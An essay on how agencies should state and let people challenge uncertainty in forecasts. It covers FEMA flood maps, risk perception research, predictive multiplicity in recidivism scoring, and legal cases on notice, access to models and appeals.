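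For insurance prices, the natural choice is the average over the whole range. For a house on the line, that is about 1.3 percent a year rather than 1, because the yearly chance could be further above 1 percent than below it. For demolition, a county should arguably use the bottom of the range, because the loss is permanent and the county can often spend a year improving its estimate first. This argument is weaker where a flood would probably kill someone, since the family would be in danger during that year.

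The advisory council complained in 2023 that the present method underestimates the 1-percent flood half the time, according to Undark. Any middle estimate does this. In the example, 225 is about as likely to be too high as too low. The council was objecting to the choice of a middle estimate. It proposed two larger zones, one for the insurance requirement under today's conditions and a still larger one for building rules that would account for future flooding. Larger zones would include more houses that later flood, but also burden more that never do. The threshold rule is the way to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

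### How people read the numbers

"Engineers speak in probabilities; the public hears schedules," according to an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026). *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn, 2017) tested this. According to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, each of 243 students saw the flood levels of an imaginary creek labelled with return periods such as "10-year flood", yearly percentages, or just the letters A, B and C. Some were told that a flood at the 10-year mark had happened last year, and others that the last one was ten years ago. All of them then marked how likely they thought another flood was on a line without numbers.

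Students who saw return periods thought a flood more likely if none had come for ten years, as if one were due. Students who saw only letters made the opposite mistake and expected another flood if one had come the year before. The timing of the last flood least influenced those who saw percentages, though they still tended to overestimate the risk. A second experiment, with 803 people online, found the same pattern. Percentages also did not significantly reduce concern, despite the common worry that "1 percent" sounds harmless. The creek was imaginary and nobody had to buy insurance, so the experiments show how people interpret forecasts but give little evidence of what owners would do.

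Another problem is that people round small yearly percentages down to zero. In *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, a survey confined to flood-prone postcodes, 28 percent of respondents expected that a flood would never reach their home. Stating the chance over a longer period helps. The Technical Mapping Advisory Council cites 2018 experiments in which a longer horizon made people more willing to buy flood insurance. According to PreventionWeb's *USA: Communicating flood risk*, FEMA's internal testing also favoured giving the chance as a percentage for a stated period. The same article reports a University of Chicago survey in which people responded more to the likely damage than to the likelihood. As with the threshold, the agency should fix the period in advance.

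Words convey a forecast's uncertainty less reliably than numbers. A British government review, *Communication and dissemination of probabilistic flood warnings*, concluded from limited research that people often interpret "possible" or "unlikely" differently from how the forecaster meant them.

A wide range is more likely to contain the truth than a narrow one. But in experiments with sea-level and temperature forecasts, people more often took a wide range as a sign that the forecaster was unsure, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. So an agency that honestly reports 22 to 92 percent may look less competent than one that reports 50 to 60 percent without justification. Explaining why the range is wide ("we have only 50 years of records") probably helps, though that is a guess.

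The most recent evidence on maps themselves is Rourke (2026), *Moving Past FEMA Flood Maps*, preliminary work for the US association of state insurance regulators. Rourke assigned 1,262 people to FEMA's map site, to a site called Strong Homes, to Flood Facts (a dashboard of 23 years of flood events), or to Flood Facts combined with one of the other two. Strong Homes scored higher than the FEMA maps on ease of use, how well people felt they understood their risk, and how much at risk they felt. When people rated whether the text and numbers made the risk clear, the significant differences between sites were modest, at 0.30 to 0.44 of a point on a five-point scale. These ratings are opinions, which Rourke did not compare with the real flood risk at each address, and a site that exaggerated the risk would also make people feel more at risk. An agency should worry more that 42 percent of respondents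 thought ordinary homeowner's insurance covers floods, because even a perfect probability is of little use to people who believe that.

### FEMA's move towards graded maps

Since 2019 FEMA has been working on the Future of Flood Risk Data (FFRD), which would replace "in or out" of the flood zone with a scale. *FEMA's National Flood Mapping Program and the Importance of Flood Hazard Identification* (2025), by the Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM), describes the project. It would grade each property's risk from the 5-year flood to the 2,000-year flood, and would include rain that pools far from any river and water released by failing dams and levees. FEMA's technical site for the project, *About FFRD*, gives the aim as describing flood risk consistently nationwide, "with uncertainty". On such a map, the house on the bend would have about a 2.6 percent chance of flooding each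 year, and a neighbour on 103-foot ground about 0.4 percent.

Progress has been poor. ASFPM expected three pilot studies to finish in 2025 and 2026. But in January 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the advisory council, along with every other advisory committee in the Department of Homeland Security, and FEMA never published the council's 2024 report. By August 2025 FEMA had lost at least a quarter of its staff, and Undark found little about the graded data on FEMA's website beyond a one-page fact sheet from 2020. FEMA's mapping money for 2026 goes first to finishing more than 1,000 projects already under way, according to WaterISAC's *FEMA Makes $56 Million Available for Flood Risk Management*. As of late 2026, the single line still determines who must buy insurance.

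Graded data would let different consequences start at different grades, which a single cut-off cannot do, but somebody would still have to decide the grade at which a bank must require insurance. The grades also need error bars. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that FEMA did not consistently run sensitivity analyses on its National Risk Index, which scores places for many natural hazards. A sensitivity analysis reruns a model with different assumptions to see how much the results change. Without one, nobody knows whether a place scoring 82 faces more risk than one scoring 78.

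### The same question for scores about people

ASFPM compares engineering models with AI models that contain no physics and marks the AI models "no" for communicating error and uncertainty. That may be fair to many commercial products, but it is too broad a claim about AI in general. Agencies can measure the uncertainty of a statistical score, and in one respect they are better placed to do so than flood engineers, because thousands of people receive scores every year and most outcomes are known within a few years.

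The usual starting point is calibration, but a tool can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for some of the people it covers. For example, police might arrest 20 percent of the people who score 20 percent, but 30 percent of one half of them and 10 percent of the other. The score is then twice the second half's arrest rate, so an agency has to check calibration separately for each group.

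A forecast can be accurate for each group and still lead to different rates of mistakes between groups. Suppose a tool gives every defendant a score of either 20 or 60 percent, both figures are exactly right in two groups of 1,000, and the court flags those who score 60 as high risk. In group A, 500 people score 60 and 500 score 20. Police arrest 400 people, and the court had flagged 200 of the 600 they do not arrest, or 33 percent. In group B, only 100 people score 60. Police arrest 240 people, and the court had flagged 40 of the 760 they do not arrest, or 5 percent. Someone who is not arrested is therefore about six times as likely to have been flagged in group A. Among those arrested, the court had failed to flag 100 of 400 in group A and 180 of 240 in group B. The flag itself is right 60 percent of the time in both groups. When a flag is sometimes wrong, and is right equally often in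 two groups with different arrest rates, the groups cannot have equal rates of both mistakes. An agency should therefore publish both rates for each group and say which one, if either, it chose to equalise. For the reasons Pollanen gives, part of the difference in arrest rates may come from where police look.

Anyone who reports an interval with a person's score has to state what the interval measures. If police arrested 100 of the last 400 people with the same score, the arrest rate is 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 29 percent. If they arrested 10 of the last 40, the rate is the same but the interval runs from 14 to 36 percent because there are fewer cases, just as a short river record makes a flood estimate less precise. Both intervals are for the arrest rate among people with that score, not for the one person in front of the judge, who will either be arrested or not.

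Another kind of doubt, with no close match in the Gumbel example, arises because researchers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about the same person. They call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) explains that this matters for appeals because an applicant refused a loan by one model has grounds to question the refusal if an equally accurate model would have granted the loan.

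*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measures how often similarly accurate models disagree about the same person. Its case is RisCanvi, a tool Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009 to rate how likely inmates are to return to prison. Officials consider the rating in decisions on parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo used records of about 10,100 releases before 2019 to build 78 simple scoring models with nearly equal accuracy and similar error rates across groups, then scored the 1,881 people released in 2019. Any two models gave a person the same label 91 percent of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of people, but the labels of more than 560 others would depend on which model the prison service picked. Most of those 560 were close to the cut-off, like the houses in the 230-foot strip.

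*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), on medical predictions, cites a rule that independently trained models disagree about as often as they are wrong. The scoring models that Singh and Castillo started from were wrong about roughly 35 percent of people, so by that rule one would expect far less agreement than 91 percent. Singh and Castillo explain that their models mostly make the same mistakes, partly because they all had to meet the same requirements. An inmate whom all 78 models label high-risk therefore cannot object that the models disagree, but all of them may still be wrong about that inmate. A team that chose different data, or a different definition of reoffending, would probably find more disagreement.

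Forecasts of quantities over time look less stable. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) tested near-best models on a range of time series. For almost every point forecast in most of the series, at least two of these models differed by more than half of the best model's average error.

An agency can measure multiplicity for one person. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists several ways to do this. The easiest to explain is the prediction range, which is the gap between the lowest and highest probability that equally good models give the same person. Another measure counts how often the models' predictions conflict after small changes to the person's details.

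As a remedy, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest of the 78 scores. Compared with the ordinary scoring model, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk from 43 to 28 percent and raised the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk from 17 to 31 percent. In a group of 1,000 with the 2019 reoffending rate, that is about 108 fewer people wrongly labelled and 41 more reoffenders missed. Using the lowest score is worthwhile unless missing a reoffender is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone. Part of the gain comes from training data that overstated reoffending, because nobody could yet confirm which recently released people had stayed out of prison. Singh and Castillo answer that any agency training a model on recent releases has this problem, which seems right, but a tool without this problem would gain less.

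### Whether candour invites delay

Officials have a practical reason not to disclose this uncertainty. If FEMA admits that the water might reach anywhere from 100.8 to 103.1 feet, every owner in the strip can use that range as evidence in a lawsuit, and developers will argue for the lower figure. FEMA asked the Technical Mapping Advisory Council how it could explain uncertainty without losing credibility. The council conceded that candour could lead to calls for weaker building standards, a smaller insurance zone or subsidised premiums, all of which would leave more people exposed. Courts and child-welfare agencies similarly fear that every lawyer will quote the bottom of the range.

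The council still recommended publishing the uncertainty. It proposed a shaded band on either side of the map's existing line and provisionally named it the flood uncertainty band. The line would stay at the middle estimate and keep its legal force, so an owner could not escape a requirement by being in the shaded area. The council argued mainly that the line alone already does harm, because people outside it conclude that they are safe. When Hurricane Helene struck, less than 1 percent of homes in Liz Barker's county had federal flood insurance, according to figures cited by ABC News. Cost explains some of that, as it did for Barker. The band would also give lenders and towns a reason to act beyond the line, so it would not help only people who want less regulation.

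To limit appeals, the council suggested that a challenger's estimate within one standard deviation of FEMA's should count as confirming it. On the river bend that is about 0.7 feet either way, so an engineer who puts the water at 101.5 feet instead of 102 would change nothing, but one who puts it at 101 might. This would prevent many pointless disputes, and FEMA has used a similar argument to defend its New York maps. But the agency's middle estimate would stand without proof, while the owner would have to show a difference of more than one standard deviation. That may be tolerable when the stake is an insurance premium. When the stake is the house, Catalonia's lowest-score rule is the better model because it resolves doubt against the institution and settles in advance the cases that people near the cut-off would otherwise have to argue.

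The council asked FEMA to test the band with the public before making it standard. A trial could also compare the number of appeals in places with and without the band, to see whether the fear of litigation is justified. Leaving the band out gives an agency little protection against lawsuits, because any competent engineer can calculate it from public flow records, and the agency will then have to explain why it was omitted.

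### What to put in the statement

A usable statement of uncertainty fits on a page and gives the person enough information to decide whether challenging the forecast is worthwhile. The house figures below come from the worked example. The defendant's figures are invented, based on the 11 percent flag discussed earlier.

| Item | House on the bend | Defendant with a "high risk" flag |
|---|---|---|
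| Event and period | Water reaches the ground beside the house within 30 years | Arrest for a violent felony before trial |
| Best estimate | 55 percent | 11 percent |
| Range, and where it comes from | 22 to 92 percent, from 50 years of river records | 8 to 14 percent, from 400 earlier defendants with the same flag |
| What the range leaves out | Blocked bridges, a changing climate, errors in ground height | People whom judges detained; charges that reflect where police patrol |
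| Distance from the cut-off | Ground is 1 foot below the mapped water height | 9 of 78 equally accurate models would not have raised the flag |
| Evidence that would change the result | A survey showing ground at or above 102 feet | A corrected criminal record or age |
| Past performance | Flooded houses inside and outside the zone in the last large flood | Share of flags that were correct, overall and for each group |
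| Figure the agency acts on | The middle for insurance, the bottom for compulsory purchase | The lowest score among the equally accurate models |

The agency should test a draft of the page before sending it out, and the creek experiment is cheap to copy. The agency can show versions of the page to a few hundred people, tell some of them that a flood came last year, and ask everyone how likely the event is and whether they would challenge the decision. If the answers depend more on hearing about last year's flood than on the number, the page needs rewriting.

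## Giving notice and access to the model

The one-page statement helps only if it arrives while the person can still object and someone outside the agency can check it. To challenge a forecast, people need to know that an agency used one about them, what the result was, which facts about them went into it, how far off it might be and the deadline for objecting. They also need enough access to the model to test it. An owner who has never seen the mapped ground height has no reason to pay a surveyor, and a survey that arrives a week after the deadline is much less useful.

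American courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide how much notice and access the government owes. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to take it by mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. If a decision rests on a forecast and the agency keeps its model secret, the person asking for access can't show how often the model is wrong, and the frequency of errors is the main argument for access. In the two American cases where people won access or its equivalent, the judges relied heavily on the agencies' own admissions.

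### How FEMA announces a new map

FEMA sends the preliminary map and its engineering report to the town or county. According to FEMA's *Appeals and Comments*, it also meets local officials in person, publishes a notice in the Federal Register (the US government's daily journal), announces the appeal period twice in a local newspaper and writes to the community with the dates. These steps do not include a letter to each owner whose house the new map places in the flood zone. Some communities hold open houses where residents can look up their street, and FEMA's staff may work with local radio and television stations. An owner who misses all of this may first hear of the change when the bank demands flood insurance.

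Under FEMA's *Guidance for Flood Risk Analysis and Mapping, Appeal and Comment Processing* (2023), the 90-day appeal period begins the day after the second newspaper notice, and FEMA cannot extend it for any reason. Residents send their appeals to the head of the local government, who passes them on with an opinion on whether the evidence justifies an appeal. An engineer or surveyor must certify the data. FEMA treats evidence that arrives late or without certification as a "comment". It still reads comments and sometimes issues a revised map with a new appeal period in response.

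FEMA announced on August 20, 2026, that residents of Volusia County, on Florida's Atlantic coast, had 90 days to respond to proposed changes to their flood maps. *Volusia County residents have 90 days to appeal new federal flood maps* (WFTV, 2026) reported the announcement eight days later but gave no closing date. The window starts with the second newspaper notice, so it closed on November 18 if that notice ran on August 20, or on November 25 if it ran a week later. The county accepted submissions only for property outside city limits. People inside a city had to file with their city government, and a postal address does not always show which side of the limit a house is on. County officials said their staff had not made the maps and could not answer questions about specific details, so residents had to call a FEMA helpline for those.

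Suppose an owner hears about the map from a neighbour on day 30 of the 90-day appeal period, waits three weeks for an engineer to become free and then four weeks for FEMA to send the model files. Eleven days remain to test the model and write the appeal. The engineering report describes the estimated flows and water heights, but an engineer who suspects that FEMA left out a side channel needs the model files to check. Even with the files, an engineer may be unable to reproduce FEMA's model, as happened in Palm Beach County, Florida.

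FEMA could fix part of this cheaply. It already runs a public website that shows where each preliminary map differs from the old one. By matching those changes against local property records, it could list every address that enters the flood zone and send each owner a letter with the appeal deadline, the office to write to, the ground height FEMA assumed and the water height it estimated. Starting the 90-day appeal period only once FEMA had mailed the letters and released the model files would add some weeks to a mapping process that already takes years.

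### Letters without reasons in Idaho

In Idaho, people received individual letters, but these were no use for an appeal. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities were living at home or in the community with support from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each year an assessor interviewed them and filled in a form, which the state's software used to cap Medicaid spending on each person's care. In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sent notices of reduced budgets. The lawsuit that followed alleged cuts of up to 42 percent, according to Courthouse News. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers told Courthouse News that the state refused to show anyone the formula until they sued.

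The budget formula in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* was a spreadsheet. The 2016 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho goes through one woman's calculation. Her budget started at $24,476.75, and the software subtracted $3,190.68 when the assessor entered her age, added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements, and made further adjustments for other entries. Anyone with a calculator could check the arithmetic, but the notices did not explain why a budget had fallen since the year before. In a ruling quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote that one version of the notice gave people "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" their budgets.

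Winmill rejected three versions of the notice. The third had a single box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in what the person could do. Winmill wanted separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a written explanation beside "verified", because people would dispute the two claims differently. Someone can dispute "I watched you dress without help" by describing that morning. If the assessor heard about it from a care worker, the person needs to know who said so.

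The plaintiffs' case got much stronger once they could see the data. The department had started with the records of 3,512 people and, after discarding those with errors and gaps, built the tool on 733 of them. One record gave a person a budget of $24 million. The area around Caldwell was under-represented because of a change in record-keeping. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of people, or 360 to 540 people, but nobody had checked the actual number. The state abolished a stage at which a human reviewed the budget, even though reviewers had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure overstates the tool's general error rate, since people with bad budgets are more likely to ask for a second look, but it is still a very poor record.

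The state also withheld part of the input. Assessors scored each person in a commercial booklet of about 20 pages and copied the totals onto worksheets by hand. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at their hearing. Winmill found that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

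The court also thought that even a good notice would not be enough for people who could not act on it. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay anyone to help with an appeal. Winmill ordered the department to get a commitment from a competent helper before it confirmed any cut.

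The parties settled in 2016. Participants can now copy the whole booklet, and the state promised clearer notices, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Developing a better tool has been harder and has gone badly. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state still had no fair replacement when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process. By 2016 the court had already ordered Idaho to pay $400,234 in the plaintiffs' legal fees, much of it for work that began with finding out how a spreadsheet calculated its totals.

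### A secret formula for Houston's teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the average progress across Texas. SAS, the software company that calculated the scores, kept its method secret from the district as well as the teachers, so the district could not have shown teachers the formula. The score measures past work, but the district used it to decide who should go on teaching. It has the same weakness as a forecast, since nobody can observe a teacher's "effectiveness" directly and compare it with the score.

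*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, concerned a school district that used value-added scores to help decide which teachers to keep. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20 and 25 percent of the teachers with that rating left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. SAS divided each score by its standard error, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five classes. The teachers' expert pointed out that there is no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

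The teachers' union sued in 2014. The district admitted that it did not check the scores, that mistakes could happen and that teachers could not recalculate the scores themselves. The teachers' expert also failed to recalculate them, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. Even a proven mistake would not have been corrected promptly, because SAS would have had to recalculate the whole district's scores at the district's expense, and other teachers' scores might have changed. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that the accuracy of one score depended on the accuracy of all of them, so a teacher would need everyone's data to check her own score.

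Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed the samples. An appeals court had held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves, and Smith reasoned that teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores. The district objected that the Constitution does not require SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said the district must then stop using the scores for dismissals. This makes the agency that chose a secret tool bear the consequences of the secrecy, which seems right to me as a rule for public bodies generally.

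The ruling allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial but did not decide it, and no trial took place. Smith also rejected their argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A right to check a forecast is therefore separate from a right to an accurate one. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the national teachers' union AFT, the district settled that autumn, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal costs and not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers cannot independently test. The union's local president said no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

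### When the score is only "one factor"

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled the other way in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American decision on a secret score. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS scores, and the developer would not disclose the weights behind them. The court upheld the sentence, holding that a judge may consider such a score if it does not determine the outcome. It noted that Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the score. It also required a written warning to judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its weights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

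Loomis got the inputs and, instead of the formula, a caution to his judge. Such a warning does little for the defendant, because a judge who reads that nobody outside the company knows how the score works still has the score and doesn't know how much to discount it.

The weight of the case falls on whether the score decided anything, and agencies will usually maintain that theirs did not. Houston did. Its lawyers called the value-added score one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider, and Smith did not believe them, given the 15 percent goal. An agency should have to settle the point with figures. If a court detains 90 percent of the defendants whom a tool flags and 10 percent of the rest, the score is deciding most cases, whatever the policy document says. (Some of that gap would exist anyway, because judges and the tool look at the same criminal record, so the best evidence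 is how judges ruled before the tool arrived.)

### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives people a right to know what an organisation has done with their data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone and entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It also gives some of the people affected a right to human review.

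SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described the method in broad terms but refused to name the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Had the Court of Justice accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have had nobody to ask, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated. The same problem could arise wherever a county buys its risk scores from a contractor.

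A little over a year later, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the explanation has to contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit, so this was evidently not the calculation that had led to the refusal. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. They suggested telling her how much the result would have changed if the facts about her had been different.

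That kind of explanation is useful, but it can be clear and helpful and still be false, and the customer in this case seems to have received something close to that. An expert for the Vienna court proposed a good way to check. The agency would disclose the customer's data, the formula and the value it gave her for each factor, along with a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could see whether the rule had produced them. The Court of Justice did not make that list a minimum requirement. If the agency thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

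Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in it, and of the decision's main elements, if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes tools for judging credit, eligibility for public benefits and the risk of reoffending, so a defendant could use this right even if the judge had only read a score.

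It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July 27, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that the postponement does not affect it. But a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until a court settles the question, people have a safer claim under the GDPR, though that law does not cover criminal courts. Neither right would be much use against a flood map, because the map covers a valley and contains no personal data.

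### What each level of access can reveal

| Access | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation in words | A reason that does not apply to the person | Wrong figures, or a false explanation |
| The inputs | A wrong ground height, a pupil the teacher never taught, someone else's conviction | A formula that handles correct facts badly |
| Running the model with changed inputs | Arithmetic that does not match the notice; a result that flips on a trivial change | Bad records behind the formula |
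| Code, training data and past results | Coding errors, discarded records, groups for whom the forecast is often wrong | A badly chosen target, such as arrests in place of crimes, unless someone questions it |

How much access is enough depends on how the model is built. In Idaho, the inputs and a list of dollar amounts were enough to check one person's budget completely. In Houston, a teacher could not have checked her score with certainty even with all her own pupils' marks, because it depended on everybody else's. With a large neural network, a reader can learn very little from the code and parameters alone, so being able to run the model matters more than being able to read it.

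People who can run a simple model can work out nearly all of its formula. For an additive tool like Idaho's, with 30 questions and four possible answers to each, one run gives a starting total. Changing one answer at a time takes three more runs per question, so 1 + 30 × 3 = 91 runs recover every amount in the formula. But no number of runs would have revealed that Idaho built its formula on 733 of 3,512 records. Somebody has to see the data to find that out, or to check the complaint, which Education Week (2017) reported, that Houston's scores put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils at a disadvantage.

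A defendant with two days to prepare cannot audit code, and most homeowners would not know how. The explanation and the inputs should therefore come with the notice. The other two levels are more useful to those who act for many people, such as a public defender's office, a union or a county engineer. The agency should give them that access before it first uses the model. I think an agency that can't provide all four levels should not use the model for decisions that take away a person's home or liberty.

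### Secrecy and gaming

Companies that sell forecasting tools argue that competitors would copy the tools if the details came out. Courts have long dealt with this concern by granting access under seal, which lets lawyers and experts see the material but not share it. Winmill suggested this for the Idaho booklet, whose publisher feared substantial losses, and pointed out that people needed only the scoring pages and worksheets. The EU's approach is to send the secret to a judge or regulator.

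Sealed access has weaknesses too. A person who may lose their home may never see the evidence and has to trust an expert, whom somebody must pay. A regulator may not have staff who can read code. Sealed access also fails if the seller withholds some of what the expert needs, which is why Houston's expert could see code but could not reproduce a single score. The test should be whether an outside expert can use the person's inputs to reproduce the model's result. An agency can write that test into the contract before it buys the tool, when it has the most bargaining power.

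The other objection is that people who know how a model works will game it. This objection is weak for many inputs. Defendants can't change their age or their past arrests. An owner who raises the site above the base flood elevation to get a better result on the map has made the house safer, which is the purpose of the rule. The objection is stronger for questionnaires, where people can change an answer without changing anything else. The Idaho publisher worried about "teaching to the test", and a seal does not fully prevent that, because the same people go through the assessment every year and would remember which answers raised their budgets.

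Idaho's assessors also observed the person being assessed and read medical records, so they could check answers against other evidence. An agency without such a check already relies on unverified answers, and some applicants will work out the scoring from friends or earlier assessments even if the agency doesn't publish it. If the agency keeps the scoring secret, honest applicants are the ones who cannot find errors in their files.

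## Setting the grounds of appeal and the burden of proof

An owner who gets the model files and finds a mistake in them still has to persuade FEMA that the mistake counts. Under the U.S. Code, an appellant can appeal only with knowledge or information indicating that a proposed flood height or zone is "scientifically or technically incorrect". Congress did not specify how much the appellant has to prove, and FEMA set that standard by regulation.

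### What FEMA accepts as proof

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeals from Proposed Flood Elevation Determinations* describes scientific correctness as "often a matter of degree", so an appellant normally has to show that another method, or another way of applying FEMA's method, gives "more correct" estimates of the base flood elevation. Showing that FEMA's engineers did something doubtful is not enough. The exceptions are mistakes in arithmetic or measurement and physical changes to the land or river, where right and wrong are clearer. FEMA's guidance to its staff lists what an appellant must send in each case.

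| Kind of error | Example | What the appellant must send | Who redoes the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Engineers added two flows wrongly | The location of the mistake | FEMA |
| Measurement | A surveyor recorded a bridge 2 feet too low | The correct height, certified by an engineer or surveyor | FEMA |
| Natural change | The river has cut a new channel since the survey | New measurements and a revised analysis showing that the change affects the result | The appellant, then FEMA |
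| Method misapplied, or poor data | The engineers left out a side channel | FEMA's own method rerun with each change itemised, and new flood heights and boundaries | The appellant |
| Wrong method or assumption | The river model cannot handle water spreading over a flat plain | A complete alternative analysis, with reasons why it is better, and new flood heights and boundaries | The appellant |

An owner who thinks FEMA used poor flow records has to re-estimate the flows, run them through a river model, and redraw the flood profiles and the zone boundary. Errors at the start of this process affect the most houses and are the most expensive to prove, because the appellant has to redo every later step. New ground heights are easier to use, but FEMA may ignore data that are only newer and would not measurably change the map.

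Elsewhere, the same regulation sets a lower standard. A resident's appeal must contain data that "tend to negate or contradict" FEMA's findings, and FEMA must take full account of any such data a community submits. FEMA can therefore consider evidence that casts real doubt on a map and still reject a town's appeal because nobody has calculated a better flood height.

### "My home has never flooded"

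Many owners have no technical evidence, only the fact that they have lived in the house for fifty years and it has always stayed dry.

Fifty years without a flood is weaker evidence against FEMA's estimate than it feels. A house with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has about a 61 percent chance of staying dry for fifty years. If the owner is right and the annual chance is only 0.2 percent, the chance of staying dry that long is about 90 percent. Fifty dry years are only 1.5 times as likely if the owner is right than if FEMA is. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should raise the owner's chance of being right to about 60 percent.

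But the same record would be strong evidence against a much higher forecast. If the map implied a 10 percent chance of flooding each year, only about one house in 200 would stay dry for fifty years. Pooling the records of separate rivers also helps, as in the back-test of a hundred gauges, but twenty dry houses on one street don't count as twenty separate records, because they all depend on the same river.

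In an appeal that a panel of five experts decided in January 2024, Palm Beach County, Florida, repeatedly hinted that FEMA's proposed flood heights were too high because no recorded water level in the county had come close to them. The panel rejected this inference in its *Panel Decision and Report* (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2024) because a local record may not include a single severe hurricane and because the sea is rising. It accepted that past water levels are a better guide on the Great Lakes and the Pacific coast, where hurricanes do not dominate the risk.

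The panel went too far, however, in calling any reliance on the historical record inappropriate for describing a community's flood risk. FEMA had tested the disputed model against five past hurricanes, using water levels measured at 244 points. Fifty years without a severe flood is weak evidence of how probable a rare flood is, but water levels measured during a storm are a direct check on the model's simulation of that storm.

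The fact that a house has never flooded is a poor ground of appeal. An owner has a much better one if the model puts two feet of water in the kitchen during Hurricane Wilma and a photograph from the next morning shows the kitchen dry. To argue this way, owners need the agency to publish what its model calculates for past storms at each address. New York City's engineers had the model files, and their main argument on appeal was of this kind.

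### New York City's 4-foot error

FEMA had last updated New York's coastal flood risk in 1983. Its new draft maps put 35,000 more homes and buildings in the high-risk zone, according to a joint announcement with the city (FEMA, 2016). The city appealed in the summer of 2015. It had hired an engineering firm the year before, according to WNYC's *The Fight Over the City's Flood Zones Will Matter for Years*, so it did not have to fit the work into the 90-day appeal period.

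FEMA's calculation covered both hurricanes and the larger, slower storms, such as nor'easters, that reach New York more often. For the slower storms, FEMA's engineers simulated 30 past storms, combined them with tides, and used the resulting water heights to estimate the 1-percent flood. The city's engineers compared the simulations with observations and found that, in a 1950 storm, the simulated water peaked about 4 feet above the observed level. Correcting that storm alone lowered the estimate of the 1-percent flood at the Battery, on the southern tip of Manhattan, from 11.6 to 10.2 feet above mean sea level.

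It may seem odd that one storm could matter so much, but the largest events in a record do most to fix the top of the curve. The river with 50 years of measurements, where the 1-percent flow came out at 225 cubic metres per second, behaves in the same way. Suppose the true peak in one of those years was 180 and somebody entered 300. The mean rises from 100 to 102.4 and the standard deviation from 40 to about 47.7, so the 1-percent flow becomes

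102.4 + 3.14 × 47.7 ≈ 252

A single wrong entry out of fifty raises the estimate by 12 percent, and the water surface by about 0.8 feet.

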